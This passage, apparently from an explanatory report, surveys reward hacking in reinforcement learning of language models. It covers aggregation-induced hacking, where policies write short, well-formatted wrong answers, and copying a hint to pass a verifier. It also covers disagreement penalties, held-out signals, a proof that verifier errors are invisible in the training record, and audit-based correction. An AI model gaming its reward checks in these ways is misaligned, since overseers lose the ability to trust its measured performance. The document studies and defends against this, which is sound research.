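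### The cost to unusual outputs

Formats also disagree about good outputs that look unfamiliar. Suppose a fourth summary, written as the question the poster would ask a friend, is the best, with a true reward of 7. The comparison model gives it 11 and the rating model gives it 7, but the critique scorer penalises summaries that aren't in the third person and gives it 3. The mean is 7, which matches the true reward. But with $\lambda$ above 0.1, this summary ranks below the padded one, and with $\lambda$ above 0.2 it also ranks below the ordinary faithful one. The lowest-score rule ranks it below both.

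The 2024 summarisation study reports a possible case of this. With the penalty, the policy's gold score improved while its ordinary reward-model score fell. The researchers suggest that the penalty may keep the policy from exploring both good and bad outputs that are unlike the training data.

Penalising disagreement is likely to do more harm when the signals come in different formats. Ratings and comparisons conflict on many ordinary pairs because of noise and rounding, and a penalty counts these conflicts against the output. Scores on mismatched scales would add disagreement unrelated to quality.

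Using several signals also takes more computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticises ensembles because every reward model has to be kept in memory during training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) makes the same criticism of adding a preference model or a language-model judge to a verifier.

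### Penalties on signals of different kinds

Reward checks can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with three equally weighted checks, for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. This could happen even if every check scored correctly, because a wrong answer can still be perfectly formatted.

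Their remedy uses averages over training instead of single outputs. It raises the weight of any signal that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving, and lowers the weight of signals near their maximum. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Format compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6% |
| Fixed weights | 37.5% | 94.4% |
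| Adjusted weights | 60.7% | 70.2% |

Fixed weights made the model much worse at mathematics, and adjusting them reversed the decline. But the adjustment rule gives more weight to signals that lag, and a signal can also lag because it is wrong. If a verifier rejected many correct answers, the rule would increase its weight and therefore the effect of its errors.

Training can also penalise an output only when a critic objects to something the reward model favours. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model periodically read samples of the policy's outputs during training. The language model writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies them to every new output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept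 raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results.

Without the penalties, some of the habits spread to most responses and even into the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. The method still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so the penalties did more than correct a fixed list of faults. Tarek and Beheshti, by contrast, wrote penalties for only two tricks in advance. New penalties can adapt to changes in the policy, but only if the language model that writes them detects the fault. A language model that shares the reward model's preference for padding, for example, will never write a penalty for it.

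### How the warning disappears

When a policy trains on the mean of several signals, growing disagreement can be a sign that it is producing outputs on which the signals are unreliable. Coste and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, the variance across their five reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value during training on the mean, but rose by only about 20% when training included a variance penalty.

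The smaller rise reflects a better policy in that experiment, but a developer could not tell this from the variance alone. The penalty pushes the policy towards any output on which the signals agree. Some of these outputs are good, but others exploit an error that all the signals share. Disagreement stays low in both cases, so it no longer distinguishes them.

A format kept out of the reward, like the reference panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used, doesn't lose its value in this way, because training never pushes the policy to satisfy it. In the example with three summaries, suppose the developer trains on the mean of the comparison and rating scores and holds out the critique score. Training favours the wrong-week summary, which has a mean of 9, but its critique score of 3 is lower than the faithful summary's 4. A falling critique score would therefore be a warning. If the critique score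 were part of a variance penalty instead, the policy would avoid this summary, but the developer would have no held-out score for checking the policy's later summaries.

The held-out critique score does not protect against the padded summary, because it rates that summary above the faithful one. A developer with several formats can penalise disagreement among some of them and hold out the one whose errors seem least like the others'. With only two, the developer has to choose between penalising disagreement to prevent some hacks and holding one format out to detect them.

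### Errors that no training record can reveal

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that training with a verifier can reveal little about its mistakes. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The *training record* contains all the prompts, responses and verdicts, and the policy's parameters and gradients at every step.

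The main argument starts with any division of the accepted responses into correct ones and errors, then swaps the two groups. The verifier accepts both groups, so it gives the same rewards as before. The policy then receives the same updates and writes the same responses, so the training record is identical. A method that uses only this record must therefore reach the same conclusion in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

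No such method can therefore distinguish a run with accepted errors from a run without any. Even given that errors exist, it can't guarantee better than even odds of labelling a given accepted response correctly. Nor can it guarantee to make errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because an update that did so would, after the swap, make correct responses rarer but not errors. A KL penalty doesn't remove this last limit, since it restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

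These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible division. A monitor with some knowledge of the task can rule out many divisions, but that knowledge comes from outside the training record. For example, someone who can do arithmetic can see that a sum is wrong without the verifier.

Adding formats doesn't remove the problem for errors that all of them share. Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent result for numerical scores. For any quantity $h$ that varies between outputs, one can add $h$ to the true reward and subtract it from every signal's error:

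$$\hat r_j=r^*+e_j=(r^*+h)+(e_j-h)$$

The padded summary's scores of 7, 6 and 5 fit two explanations equally well. The summary could be poor, with a true reward of 2 and errors of +5, +4 and +3, or good, with a true reward of 6 and errors of +1, 0 and −1. The scores and the disagreements between them are the same in both cases. One careful reading of the summary would settle which is right, but more signals with the same shared error would not, however many were added.

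### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use such readings to change the direction of training. An *audit* checks whether an accepted response is correct. Their method uses the audited responses to estimate $\hat h$, the direction in which moving the policy's parameters would produce more accepted errors. If it audits a random quarter of the accepted responses, it counts each error it finds four times to account for errors in the responses it didn't check.

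Moving directly against $\hat h$ can also make correct responses rarer, because both kinds of response depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of $\hat h$ that lies along $\hat g$, the direction that raises the verifier's acceptance rate:

$$v=\hat h-\frac{\hat g^{\top}\hat h}{\|\hat g\|^2}\,\hat g$$

Training then takes its usual step and an extra step against $v$. To a first approximation, the extra step leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any probability removed from accepted errors moves to accepted correct responses.

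In the experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The researchers first taught the model to produce correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, so that all three were common when reinforcement learning began. Each run then used only 320 responses. The table gives results on new problems, averaged over five runs.

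| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| With a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

A developer who saw only the acceptance rate could not have told the best run from the worst. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 labels per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them, and kept 97% of the improvement in correctness.

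The projection, which removes the part along $\hat g$, mattered less than the audits. The final policies were slightly more accurate without it, at 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter. But the policies improved faster with it. After five rounds with full audits, correctness on a separate set of problems was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The task was about as easy to correct as possible. The main hack was the same on every prompt, so a label on one prompt taught the model something about all the other prompts. The labels were exact, and every accepted response had a chance of being audited. A language model trained on open-ended writing might have dozens of bad habits, some of them rare, and people would often disagree about which responses contain them.

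### How many trusted labels?

The 72 labels covered more than a fifth of all the responses in a run. Auditing that share of a large training run would be impossible, but the share matters less than the number of different faults and how common they are. If a fault appears in a fraction $f$ of outputs, a random sample of $n$ outputs contains at least one example with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A sample of 29 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects 10% of outputs. For a fault that affects 1%, the same chance takes 299 outputs. Reward hacking spreads as training reinforces it, so labelling a few dozen outputs at each checkpoint could reveal a common hack even when every feedback format rewards it.

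The sample has to include outputs on which the formats agree, because a disagreement penalty can't remove errors on those outputs. In Kohli's panel, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, so checking 32 of them at random would have had a 95% chance of exposing at least one error.

Measuring the shared error takes far more labels than detecting it. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems to try to guarantee an upper limit on a reward-model ensemble's remaining error. The limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

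The labels also have to be better than the signals they check. If a researcher subtracts a noisy label from every signal's score, the label's error appears in every result and looks like an error the signals share. Afrin and Shihab show that two sets of labels with unrelated errors solve this problem, because only an error the signals really share appears against both sets. They also compared two reward models from different families as possible sources of such labels. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor guide to open-ended quality. Trusted labels for open-ended work will probably have to come from people who have time to check each output and judge it separately.
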